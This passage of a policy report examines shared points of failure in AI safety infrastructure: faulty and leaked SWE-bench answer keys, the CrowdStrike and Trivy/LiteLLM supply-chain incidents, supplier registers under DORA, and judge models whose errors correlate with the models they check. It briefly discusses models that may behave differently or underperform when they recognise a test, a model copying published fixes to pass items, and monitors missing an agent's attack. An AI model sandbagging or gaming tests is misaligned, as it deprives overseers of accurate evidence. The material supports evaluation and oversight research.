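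OpenAI also checked other developers' models. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each item over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. For some items, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only an item's ID.

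*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common such leaks are. Experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece and checked whether the model's answers contained details it had not yet received. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the items. The researchers then rephrased the bug reports and disguised the code by renaming, reordering and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes did not lower scores on items dating from after the models' release, so the fall probably wasn't just because the changes made the tasks harder.

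Developers can also tune their systems to a test even if its items have not leaked. *SWE-rebench* (2025) notes that they often use parts of SWE-bench to build and adjust the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls its attempts. The scaffold can then suit this test better than it suits programming in general. Neither correcting the answer keys nor keeping the items out of training data would solve that problem.

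### The replacement had faulty answer keys too

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test. To guard against leaks, its public items come only from projects under strict open-source licences, and a separate set stays private, according to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in it than in Verified. But the items still came from old repairs, with tests that programmers had written to check a particular change.

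OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public items. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public items were broken.

Other auditors reached different totals. One checked the whole set independently and reported the results in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. In October, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI produced a corrected version, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026).

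| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | Share of items | What the auditors counted |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | 15–24% | Items that are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 27.4% (200) | Broken items |
| OpenAI, engineers | 34.1% (249) | Broken items |
| Dan and colleagues | 66% (480) | Items repaired or removed, including 223 that needed changes only to their grading files |

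If 30% of the items on Pro are broken, a model that solved every sound item would score 70%. The best reported score is 80.3%, which would require passing about 75 broken items as well. Some broken items had weak tests that accepted incomplete fixes, and OpenAI's two reviews found about 30 and 69 of these. On others, the model presumably guessed the unstated requirement or had access to the original fix. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the items it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those items.

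### Why agreement between developers gives no warning

Suppose five developers give the pylint item to their newest models, and all five models fix the bug but choose another name for the function. Each developer records a failure and loses 0.2 percentage points. When the developers compare results, they see that everyone failed and naturally conclude that the item is hard. With 82 such items, every developer could lose up to 16 points without seeing anything odd in its rivals' scores.

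Dan and colleagues have direct evidence of this from 27 items whose instructions they had repaired. Every system they had tried on the old version had failed 18 of these. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15. In one case, the repair was mainly an instruction to drop the ending ".app" from a name.

Leaked items raise everyone's scores instead. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculates the ten best results on Verified without the items it identifies as leaked, and the scores fall by up to 11.8% in relative terms. On items that take a person one to four hours, all ten scores fall by more than 20%.

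The direction of the error matters for a safety threshold. Overly strict tests understate what models can do, so several developers could miss the same dangerous ability at once. Leaks raise scores above what models would achieve on unfamiliar work, which could trigger safeguards too early. The two errors can also partly cancel out, producing a plausible score that is accurate only by coincidence.

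Some shared failures occur because the items are hard, not because the tests are faulty. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten best published results on Verified. All ten systems solved 285 items, and none solved 51. Before these systems existed, reviewers had estimated that 49% of the 285 would take under 15 minutes, but only 14% of the 51, so difficulty explains at least part of the pattern. Faults also affect some systems more than others. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* changed the ranking as well as the scores.

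### When a model recognises the test

A fixed public test is also easy for models to recognise. A model that can recite an item from its ID can presumably recognise that item when tested on it. While working on one item, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior," but this is weak evidence, since any model with a bug to fix might expect tests.

The studies behind the 2026 Singapore Consensus and Anthropic's re-runs of Mythos 5 both suggest that a model may act differently when it recognises that it is being tested. It might behave unusually well on a test of conduct, or do worse than it could on a test of a dangerous capability if it had some reason to hide the ability. Public discussion of a common test can also add clues to every model's training data that help models recognise the test, so five developers could all report reassuring results that hold only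 inside it.

### Would anyone have found these faults in a private test?

The best defence of a common test is that many people examine it. Anyone can read SWE-bench's public items, and its maintainers publish results for each item, which let Liu and colleagues audit the leaderboard without running any models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page. It also deletes the later history of each project so that models can't look up the fix. OpenAI criticised a test it had helped to create. If each developer had written its own private test from the same kind of material, the answer keys might have been just as bad, and no outsider could have checked them.

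The scrutiny was slow, though. When OpenAI launched Verified, it warned that models had probably seen the items in training, but its audit came 18 months later. Three reviewers had approved each of the 82 items that OpenAI eventually judged faulty. Epoch AI had estimated the error rate at 5–10%. The LessWrong auditor reported problems with Pro to its maintainers and says nobody replied.

Some of this delay was probably unavoidable. Certain faults appear only when a capable model writes a reasonable fix and the tests reject it, so Dan and colleagues flagged 39 items only after studying the failures of strong models. A shared test can seem sound until models are good enough to expose its faults, and by then developers may have relied on its scores for years.

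### Private items, rotation, expiry dates and several tests

Keeping test items private makes leaks less likely and makes it harder to tune models to the test. But it doesn't correct a wrong answer key, and it shuts out outside readers like those who found many of the faults in SWE-bench. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers, users, funders and regulators. In the simulation, private items brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. The simulation relies on many simplifying assumptions, and they offer it as a source of hypotheses. Letting outside auditors inspect private items in confidence would keep some of the scrutiny.

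Rotation replaces old items with new ones. *SWE-rebench* does this with an automated pipeline, and the results of Chen and colleagues on recent items suggest that it protects against leaks. But changing the items makes scores from different years harder to compare, and every new batch may contain faulty tests. Dan and colleagues needed 23 engineers and 404 hours to check one set, which included having a second engineer solve each item with revised instructions and without having seen the original fix.

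An easier option is to leave out suspect items. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens SWE-bench items for signs of memorisation and excludes the flagged ones from its headline scores. But if developers exclude different items, their models are no longer taking quite the same test.

With an expiry date, someone would have to justify keeping a test. By July 2026, there was a good case for retiring Verified even apart from its faults. Liu and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between any two neighbouring entries in the top thirty. The repaired Pro also leaves little room for improvement, since the best system solves 99.4% of it. Dan and colleagues argue that such a test is still useful for comparing weaker systems and for noticing when a product gets worse. A test could therefore expire as evidence about the most capable models but stay in use for other purposes.

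Using several tests for one capability helps because their results can disagree. OpenAI used five kinds of evaluation for o3-mini's autonomy. The model scored 61% on SWE-bench Verified but 0% on a private test in which it had to reproduce code changes by OpenAI's own engineers. OpenAI suspected that the model scored 0% partly because it did not call its tools correctly, so the private test may have been misleading as well. But the gap between the scores needed explaining, and OpenAI would not have seen it with only one test.

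This works only if the tests are made in different ways. *TestJack* (2026) points out that Pro collects its items the same way as Verified, and OpenAI's audits found overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions in both. A developer who reported both scores would have had two results with much the same weakness. A better second test would use items that experienced programmers write specifically for testing, as OpenAI now recommends.

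### Adopted by custom

SWE-bench became a common test by custom, without a legal mandate. OpenAI could therefore announce that it would stop reporting Verified scores and recommend Pro instead, then retract that recommendation five months later. By then, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. But customs can also be slow to change. *TestJack* still described Verified as the de facto standard in October 2026, eight months after OpenAI had urged other developers to abandon it.

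A legal mandate could make withdrawal even slower. If a statute had named Verified in 2025, legislators following OpenAI's advice would have had to amend it after the February audit to replace Verified with Pro, and again after July to remove Pro.

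## Security software as a common point of failure: CrowdStrike and Trivy

Security software runs inside the systems it protects, so a fault in it can bring down a company's computers. A faulty SWE-bench item can give a model the wrong score, but it can't crash the computers of the company that runs the test. In July 2024, one bad update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of computers. In March 2026, attackers caused a common compromise by taking over the vulnerability scanner Trivy and stealing credentials from organisations that used it.

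### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of attack. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor, which contain program code and go through long testing. Between versions, it sends out small configuration files that describe newly discovered attack techniques, so that sensors can respond quickly without new code.

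CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a feature added to the sensor in February 2024. The feature detects attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for months because every configuration file had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never looked for a value there. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a specific condition in that field. The sensor tried to read the missing 21st value, went past the end of its list into other memory, and crashed.

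CrowdStrike's several layers of testing all missed the mismatch because none of them tested a specific condition in the 21st field on a real sensor. The 12 automated test cases and the stress test used a wildcard there, which accepts any value, and so did the first files in real use. The program that checks each file before release approved the July file because it compared the file with the definition, which listed 21 fields.

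Outside certification didn't prevent the outage either. Microsoft certifies each version of the sensor with the configuration files that exist at the time, but CrowdStrike can send new files the next day. An AI regulator that certified a filter would have the same problem if the vendor changed the filter's rules every week.

### Why the whole computer stopped

Part of CrowdStrike's sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where this kind of mistake crashes the whole computer. In an ordinary program, it would crash only that program.

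CrowdStrike gives good reasons for running its sensor in the kernel, where it can detect every program start and file change and block malware before it acts. The sensor also loads early when the computer starts, before most things that might attack it. But the early start made recovery harder, because many machines crashed again on every restart before they could download a corrected file, and staff had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors to be back online.

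Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Microsoft attributes the scale of the disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity with enterprises that run critical services. A regulator looking only at the share of Windows machines would have concluded that CrowdStrike was a minor supplier.

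### Had regulation created the dependence?

Regulation had pushed organisations towards this kind of software, but the main rules did not require CrowdStrike's product. In May 2021, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 required civilian federal agencies to deploy "endpoint detection and response", the category to which Falcon belongs. A memorandum from the White House budget office set out the details that October. PCI DSS, a security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card payments, requires anti-malware software on all systems except those the business has judged to be free of risk. New York's financial regulator now requires large firms to use endpoint detection and response, or an equivalent that the firm's head of security approves in writing, but this rule took effect only in May 2025.

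All of these mandates require a class of tool rather than a particular product. Microsoft and several other companies sold products that could meet them, and the July fault did not crash machines that ran only those products. Many organisations would also have bought such software without a mandate, to protect against ransomware. No public count appears to show how many of the 8.5 million machines had Falcon because of a legal or contractual duty.

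This evidence suggests that regulation enlarged the market and buyers' preferences concentrated part of it on CrowdStrike. The effects of regulation and preference are hard to separate completely, because a company that must satisfy an auditor has a reason to buy what its competitors bought.

### From a scanner to an AI gateway

No law appears to have required Trivy by name either. It is free, and many developers run it in the automated pipelines that test, build and publish their software. These pipelines also hold credentials, such as the keys that authorise a new release or give access to a cloud account.

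According to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's developer Aqua Security, attackers first gained access in late February, when they exploited a misconfiguration to steal an access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and alter existing versions of an add-on that runs it in pipelines. The altered software stole credentials while the security scan finished as usual, so users saw nothing wrong. The team found the attack within about three hours, but by 22 March the attackers had regained access and were publishing more malicious versions.

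One victim was LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets an application use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. In *Security Townhall Updates*, its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain that their pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. They believe the compromised Trivy read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, because every step of the pipeline shared one environment. On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, and these stayed available for about 40 minutes. Even that short window could have affected many users, because LiteLLM is downloaded millions of times a day, according to the security firm Snyk, cited by Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

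Mercor is the clearest case of an affected AI supplier. It recruits experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed to Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Reports that the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote.

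The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, although Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed this. According to Benzinga, OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor and said that the breach did not affect its users' data. The breach could affect all three companies even if none of them used Trivy or LiteLLM, because they shared Mercor as a supplier. Mercor used LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's developers used Trivy.

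The evidence about Cisco is weaker because it rests on an anonymous source, and Cisco does not appear to have commented publicly. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats, relays a BleepingComputer report that attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to copy more than 300 of Cisco's private code repositories. BeyondMachines adds that these reportedly included the code for AI Defense, Cisco's product for protecting AI applications. If that is true, one compromised safety tool gave attackers the chance to study another for weaknesses.

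Outsiders know far more about the European Commission's breach than about Cisco's. EU institutions must by law report significant incidents within 24 hours to CERT-EU, their cybersecurity service. CERT-EU (2026) has high confidence that attackers entered one of the Commission's cloud accounts through a compromised version of Trivy, which the Commission had received through its normal software updates. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from an account that supports websites for up to 71 clients.

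Estimates of the total damage depend on what people counted. SANS Internet Storm Center cites a figure from the security firm Mandiant of more than 1,000 compromised online software environments. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* reports an estimate by another firm, CloudSEK, of 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 pipelines, with Nvidia and Amazon Web Services among those potentially affected. CloudSEK reconstructed who might have been exposed rather than counting break-ins, and says its figures need independent verification.

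### Broad access, trusted by default

Security tools need broad access to detect threats, and their users rarely think of the tools themselves as a threat. CrowdStrike's customers and LiteLLM's developers both used such tools as a precaution. The customers ran CrowdStrike's sensor in the kernel and received its configuration files automatically. The developers ran Trivy in the same environment as their release credentials and automatically accepted its newest version.

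AI safety tools often have similar access. A filter may read every request to a chatbot and can block any of them. An outside evaluator may receive an unreleased model with its safeguards off, as Irregular did. An attacker gains more by taking over a tool that protects many systems.

The two cases differ in how much of the access was necessary. CrowdStrike can reasonably argue that at least part of its sensor needs to be in the kernel. Trivy had to read LiteLLM's code, but it didn't need the keys used to publish it.

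### Staged updates and a waiting period

Before the outage, CrowdStrike did not release these configuration files in stages. It now tests each one on a small group of machines, then sends it to larger and larger groups, pausing after each to check for crashes or floods of false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to accept the files. If the July file had gone first to 1% of the 8.5 million machines, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 of them, and CrowdStrike would have known almost at once.

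Staging is much less useful against an attack like the one on Trivy. Because the scans appeared normal, the first group of users would have reported no problem, and the malicious version would have moved on to the next group. What would have helped is time for someone to inspect it. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait for a period before they adopt any new version of outside software. All of the bad releases were available only briefly:

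| Release | Time available |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike configuration file, July 2024 | 78 minutes |
| Trivy 0.69.4, March 2026 | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Altered Trivy add-on, March 2026 | About 12 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 (a separate attack) | About 2 hours |

An organisation that waited a day before accepting new releases would have avoided almost all of this. Waiting helps only if other people examine the software in the meantime, because otherwise everyone who waits installs the malicious version a day later.

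Delaying updates also carries risk, most of all for security software. CrowdStrike created its configuration files to get defences out quickly, and a customer who waits a day for a new file spends that day exposed to the attacks it would have stopped. An AI developer would face the same choice when updating a filter to block a newly discovered jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Releasing urgent rules in stages of about an hour seems a good compromise, with longer waits for new program code.

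### Version pinning

Pinning a tool means using one specific version of it until someone approves a newer one. LiteLLM's pipeline had not pinned Trivy. LiteLLM's official package for running the gateway did pin its components, and customers who used that package were not affected, according to a company notice in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Aqua Security's commercial products use a separate copy of Trivy that lags behind the public one and goes through a security review, and the company reports that the malicious version never entered that copy.

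Many users of the Trivy add-on had pinned it to a version label, but anyone who controls a project can move a label to different code, as the attackers did. Aqua Security therefore recommends pinning to a hash, a long number computed from the code, which no longer matches if anyone changes the code.

Pinning would not have protected CrowdStrike's customers. They could delay new versions of the sensor, but CrowdStrike sent configuration files to older versions too. Buyers of AI safety tools should ask for control over both kinds of update, since a vendor can change a filter's behaviour through a list of rules or a remote model while the installed program stays the same.

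A pinned tool also goes out of date. CERT-EU recommends both pinning the add-ons and keeping all pipeline tools up to date. An organisation can do both by regularly reviewing new versions and moving the pin. A law that required companies to use the latest version of a safety tool at all times would make this practice illegal, and every company that complied would install a malicious update if one were released.

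### Least privilege

Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires, would probably have stopped the chain at LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff are now separating tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments and replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones. A compromised scanner could then still misreport vulnerabilities, but it could not publish anything.

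Under this principle, CrowdStrike would move as much of its sensor as possible out of the kernel. The company says it does this as Windows adds support, but that Windows still needs significant work before a robust security product can run without a kernel driver. CrowdStrike has an interest in keeping its kernel access, but the claim is plausible.

The plans did not prevent a second attack on LiteLLM in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but did not cancel the key. An attacker used it to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories, then released a malicious version, which the security firm Wiz estimates was downloaded about 49,000 times. As with Trivy in March, an incomplete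 clean-up had left the key working, and that one key still gave access to too much.

### Running without the tool for a time

On 19 July, most affected companies could not switch the sensor off because their computers crashed before they could do so. CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, so a similar file should no longer crash the machine. A sensor could also go back to its last working file after a crash. The computer would then have slightly outdated protection for a few hours, but a hospital is better off with that computer than with one that keeps crashing.

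The sensible response to the Trivy compromise was to stop scanning until a safe version was available. LiteLLM also paused its releases. A company legally required to scan every release with Trivy would have had to break the law, run a compromised tool, or publish nothing, including urgent security fixes.

A mandate for an AI safety tool should therefore specify what developers may do when the tool is unavailable or unsafe. If a chatbot's filter can't be used, the developer might switch to a second filter, or keep the chatbot running but have it refuse questions about biology and hacking. This exception would need a time limit and a duty to tell the regulator, or developers could use it to avoid a filter they found expensive. Developers would also need to practice the switch, since an untested backup may fail when it is needed.

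### How the EU oversees shared suppliers in finance

None of these remedies shows a regulator which organisations depend on the same supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does this for finance, but it has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies only since January 2025, after the CrowdStrike outage.

Under DORA, each firm keeps a register of all its contracts for information technology services. It marks those that support a critical or important function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm or interrupt its services. For these contracts, the firm also reports on standard forms which subcontractors are behind the service, how easily it could replace the supplier, and whether it has an exit plan. National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and financial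 markets.

The authorities combine the registers and designate some suppliers as critical. They consider how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike may have too few financial customers in Europe, but the criteria could also underrate security software because it does not process payments, even though it can stop the computers that do.

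One of the three authorities then becomes the Lead Overseer of each critical supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to security or the use of subcontractors. The supplier has 60 days to agree to follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. It cannot impose such a penalty for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or stop using the service.

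Firms must also have an exit plan for each service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify an alternative supplier or a way to bring the work in-house, and firms must test it. Moving a bank to another supplier can take many months, so an exit plan would have been little use on the morning of 19 July. It is more useful against a supplier that keeps failing, a problem LiteLLM's customers may have been considering in October. For outages of a few hours, DORA separately requires business continuity plans.

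### What a register of AI safety tools would show

A regulator could ask AI developers for a similar register of their tests, judge models, filters, scanners and evaluators.

| Entry | What a regulator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Tool and supplier | How many developers rely on one evaluator, as four did on Irregular |
| Components inside the tool | Whether two filters with different names run on the same model |
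| Access | Which tools could read credentials or shut down a whole product |
| Update method | How many developers would receive a bad update within the same hour |
| Substitute, and time needed to switch | Which outages would halt releases or leave products unfiltered |

Suppose six of ten developers use filter A, three use filter B and one uses filter C. A regulator would conclude from the first entry that a fault could affect at most six developers. If the second entry shows that A and B both run on the same underlying model, a fault in that model could affect nine. No developer could discover this from its own contracts.

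DORA's register lists contracts, so an AI register that copied it exactly would have a large gap. It would have included OpenAI's entry for Mercor but might have missed LiteLLM and Trivy, which anyone can download without signing anything. DORA's more detailed rules do tell firms to track open-source libraries in important services, but separately from the register. CERT-EU recommends that organisations keep an inventory of every tool their pipelines depend on. An AI register would need that inventory as well as the contracts, at least for tools that can read credentials or change a product.

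Attackers could use the register to decide which supplier to break into first. A regulator would therefore have to protect it and publish only aggregate figures, such as the share of developers that depend on the most common filter.

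## Judge models that make the same mistakes as the models they check

A register of suppliers could show that two filters run on the same underlying model, but not that two judge models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. To find that out, someone has to give both models the same questions and compare their errors.

The monitors that missed the PyPI attack in Anthropic's tests made the same mistake as Mythos 5, taking the real internet for a simulation. Mythos 5's written reasoning may have misled them, or they may have been prone to that mistake anyway.

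### What judge models do

A judge model is usually an ordinary language model instructed to assess something. When it grades, it receives a question, another model's answer and often a list of criteria, and returns a score or a verdict such as "harmful". When it monitors an AI agent, it reads a record of the agent's actions and rates how suspicious they are. If the rating passes a threshold, other software stops the agent or alerts a person. A filter makes a similar decision about each request or answer while the user waits, so it often uses a smaller, faster model.

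Developers use judge models because people can't read everything. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would need almost 400 working years.

A judge model that has an answer key only has to compare the answer with the key. Without one, it relies on its own knowledge and may accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Safety questions rarely come with an answer key, because nobody can write down in advance every harmful reply that a chatbot might give.

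Developers generally choose their own judges. The studies below examine how similar models on the market are to each other, not the effects of a law requiring developers to use one particular judge.

### Three measures of shared mistakes

Suppose a model and a judge each answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which have four options each, and each gets 800 right. Both are right on 700 questions and both are wrong on 100. They choose the same wrong option on 60 of the 100 questions they both get wrong. Of the remaining 200 questions, the model alone is wrong on 100 and the judge alone is wrong on the other 100.

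The 2022 study by Bommasani and colleagues, *Picking on the Same Person*, compares how often all the systems fail together with how often they would do so if they failed independently:

joint failure ratio = (share of cases in which every system fails) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

In the example, this ratio is 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.20), or 2.5. A ratio of 1 means joint failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently. The measure works for any number of systems and requires only a record of which systems failed on which cases. But its maximum depends on the failure rates. For two systems that each fail 20% of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 5, while for two that each fail 1% of the time, it can reach 100. A higher ratio among systems that fail less often therefore doesn't necessarily mean they are more alike.

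Bommasani and colleagues used this ratio in the experiments described earlier. Sharing training data reliably made failures coincide, but sharing a foundation model did not always do so. Two judges built on one foundation model may therefore differ more than their origin suggests, while judges from separate companies may be more alike than expected if their training data overlap.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, look only at the questions that both models get wrong:

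agreement when both err = P(same answer | both wrong)

In the example, this is 60%. If the two models chose at random among the three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Unlike the joint failure ratio, this measure shows whether the models make the same mistake or merely fail on the same question. It doesn't show how often both fail, so two nearly perfect models could also score 60%, based on the handful of questions they both get wrong.

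Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of information in chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. They start from the share of questions on which the models agree and subtract the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and questions with K options, the expected agreement is

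p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (K − 1).

The first term covers questions that both models would get right, and the second covers those on which both would choose the same wrong option by chance. In the example, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. Observed agreement is 0.76, because the two models give the same answer on 700 questions they get right and 60 they get wrong. CAPA is therefore about 0.31. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more often than two independent models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1.

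This simple version uses only each model's final answer. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their final answers differ, but the full version counts the models as similar because their probabilities are almost identical.

| Measure | Result in the example | Result if errors were independent |
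|---|---|---|
| Joint failure ratio | 2.5 | 1 |
| Agreement when both err | 60% | 33% |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0 |
| Share of the model's wrong answers that the judge accepts | 30% | 6.7% |

The last row shows the share a safety team most needs. The judge would accept 60 of the model's 200 wrong answers because they match its own. If the two models' errors were independent, it would accept only about 13. None of the three published measures gives this share directly, but anyone with both models' answers can calculate it.

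### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues took most of their data from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face, where many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both err | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

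The random figure is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there agreed more often than they would by chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the differences between their ratings and human ratings were also strongly correlated across models.

Some of this similarity is easy to explain. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the language part of the other's model family, gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. But a Google model and one from a company called Writer did so in 99.87% of such cases, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between those two. A regulator who relied on suppliers' declarations would have counted them as separate judges.

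The effect of a shared developer depended on the leaderboard. On HELM, it added only about 2 percentage points to agreement on errors, much less than higher accuracy did. According to the study's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their shared errors, but if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agree on about 74%. On Hugging Face, sharing both a company and a base architecture added about 14 points, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. Sharing them probably matters more there because the list includes many adaptations of the same few open models.

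Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both sets of questions they used. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind that developers use as judges. Preliminary results suggested that changing a model's architecture might not make its mistakes more distinctive.

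Later studies found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had failed. Across these questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong option ranged from about 23%, the level expected from random guessing among the nine wrong options, to 100%.

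When all 37 models choose the same "wrong" answer, though, the answer key may be at fault, as it often was in SWE-bench. Faulty keys could also explain part of the link between accuracy and similarity. Suppose 3% of a test's answers are wrong. A model that scores 60% will have 40 errors per 100 questions, at most 3 of them due to the key. A model that scores 90% will have only 10 errors, and up to 3 could be due to the key. More accurate models would then agree on a larger share of their recorded errors because a larger share of those answers were actually correct. None of the measures can detect this unless people check the key.

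### How judges favour models that resemble them

Kim and colleagues next used the most accurate model from each company as a judge. The judge marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Among the less accurate models, it often overrated those from its own company the most.

Shared mistakes can turn a judge's underestimate of a model's accuracy into an overestimate. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions with four options, a weaker model is right on 60%, and the judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own. If their errors were independent, the judge would mark only about 51% of the model's answers correct. Now suppose the model, still right on 60% overall, also fails on 90% of the questions the judge gets wrong, and the two choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases.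 The judge then marks about 69% of the model's answers correct, although only 60% are.

A model that outperforms the judge instead gets a score that is too low. Suppose it is right on 90% of questions, including 60% of those the judge gets wrong. It gets no credit for being right where the judge is wrong, so its score falls to 83%, even with the same tendency to share mistakes. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this is probably the worse error, because the most capable model would look less capable than it is.

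Goel and colleagues tested the bias in a more realistic way, with 9 judges, 39 models and 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers calculated accuracy and CAPA from the multiple-choice answers, then asked the judges to mark the written answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

In one case, the judge was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. It marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge had ranked the weaker model higher.

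The same tendency appeared between models from different families. Across all the judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. Similarity had a larger effect for small judges, which is a problem for filters that use small models to save time.

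Leaderboards often exclude the judge model from the ranking to avoid bias. These results suggest that this isn't enough, because models similar to the judge remain in the ranking.

The study has limits, some of which Goel and colleagues point out. It shows that models more similar to the judge tend to get higher scores, but not that similarity raises the scores. To test that, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do this. The study also measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, whereas a safety judge usually reads long answers or records of actions. All nine judges date from 2024, so the size of the bias in late-2026 judges is uncertain.

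### Would a panel of judges help?

Taking a majority vote of several judges, an obvious remedy, can be less accurate than relying on the best one. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The study attributes this to correlated errors. That is probably part of the reason, but an equal vote also lets weak models outvote strong ones, which could produce a similar result even if the errors were less correlated.

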